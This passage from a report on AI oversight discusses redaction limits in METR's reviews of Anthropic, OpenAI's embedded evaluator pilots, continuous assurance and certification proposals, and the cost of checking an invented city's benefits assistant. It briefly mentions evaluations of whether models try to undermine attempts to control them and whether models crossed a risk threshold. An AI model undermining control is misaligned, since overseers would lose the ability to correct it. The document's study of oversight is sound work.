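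Two METR publications from 5 November 2026 show how such restrictions can work, although the redaction right covering them was broader and applied to any non-public information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it could not discuss. A reader therefore knows roughly what is missing but has to trust METR's interpretation of it.

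In the other publication, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The November review is some evidence that METR will still publish a disagreement. But Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A critical review does not answer that objection, because METR cannot make the company respond to a report that a threshold may have been crossed.

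OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with four organisations that it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce is not taking payment, though OpenAI provides the computing and must approve the staff. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that its role looks much like contract work.

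| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator may still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow, preset categories | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Staff remarks, unless OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently | How redactions and refusals to confirm remarks limit its conclusions |
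| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results about models that only OpenAI uses | What access it asked for and did not get, and whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Mowshowitz and Transluce both say these arrangements fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

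The restriction on internal models is probably the most serious for Transluce's public report, because outsiders have no other way to study those models. But Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The city could write a similar rule into its contracts. A reviewer who found that the assistant had leaked residents' data would have to keep the details out of the public report but could give them to the council's audit committee, which could act on them.

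### Proposals for continuous assurance and certification

Kim and colleagues distinguish an audit, which mainly examines a system's results after release, from assurance, which also examines how people built and run it and continues throughout the system's life. They propose a process with a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for everyone from managers to end users, a scoring guide, and a report template. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts.

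The process revealed problems specific to each system, which is encouraging. But the researchers who designed it also ran both trials, so it is not yet clear whether other reviewers would find the same problems. The researchers do not claim to have shown that good processes lead to good outcomes, and they call for larger and longer studies.

Lupo and colleagues want assurance to run continuously, like the monitoring security teams use to check that their defences work. Their framework links each legal duty to a claim about the system, then to a risk, a control and evidence that the control works. They compared thirteen existing frameworks and found that they relied on documents and lacked automation and continuous monitoring. Their own framework reached the level they call "posture-ready", but on a benchmark they designed around the same model of assurance. They also demonstrated the framework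 by applying Australian guidelines to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Neither the benchmark nor the demonstration shows that the framework detects failures sooner than other methods.

Automated checks would not have revealed the June breach any sooner. Software could check every night that the log was complete, that officers had scored their 25 answers and that somebody had responded to each alert. From 9 to 21 June, only the log check would have failed, on 17 June, because of an outage unrelated to the wrong housing answers. The claim that the assistant gives correct answers would have failed on 22 June, when the chart passed 4 and the city found out anyway. Automation would still have helped with the expired test account, and it would spare a reviewer from searching for gaps by hand. To detect the fault sooner, the city would have needed more labelled answers or notice of the new index.

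Certification has a related weakness. A certificate issued in January would describe the assistant before the provider rebuilt its search index. The city could ask for a certificate that lists the versions it covers and lapses if a monthly measurement is missing or a breach stays unresolved too long. Somebody would have to check those conditions, so it would cost more than a fixed three-year certificate.

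### What it costs a small organisation

Most of the cost of measuring is staff time. At $40 an hour, checking 753 answers costs the invented city about $2,500 a month. If each of its 40,000 eligibility conversations saves at most $4, the checking costs 1.6% of the savings. Responding to the June breach took about 130 more hours, worth about $5,000, which is less than one day of wrong housing answers would have cost.

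Checks would use a much larger share of a small town's savings, because the number needed hardly falls with the number of conversations. A town with 2,000 eligibility conversations a month would still need about 547 checks for the same margin of error. These would cost about $1,800 a month, or 23% of its savings. Judging compliance with the limit once a quarter would reduce this to about 9%, but the town might then learn of a breach two months later.

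Outside review is harder to price. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Those sums are little help in estimating what a town would pay. Kim and colleagues note that many organisations cannot afford to design their own assurance process, and they have put their materials online. Two towns could also review each other without charging a fee, each spending about 25 hours a year to rescore 300 answers.

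Twenty towns that used the same assistant could also share the monthly checks. Each would spend a little over three hours scoring about 38 answers, and together they would know the assistant's overall error rate as precisely as the city does. But 38 answers are too few to reveal that the assistant has misread one town's rules, so each town would still need a short fixed test based on its own rules.
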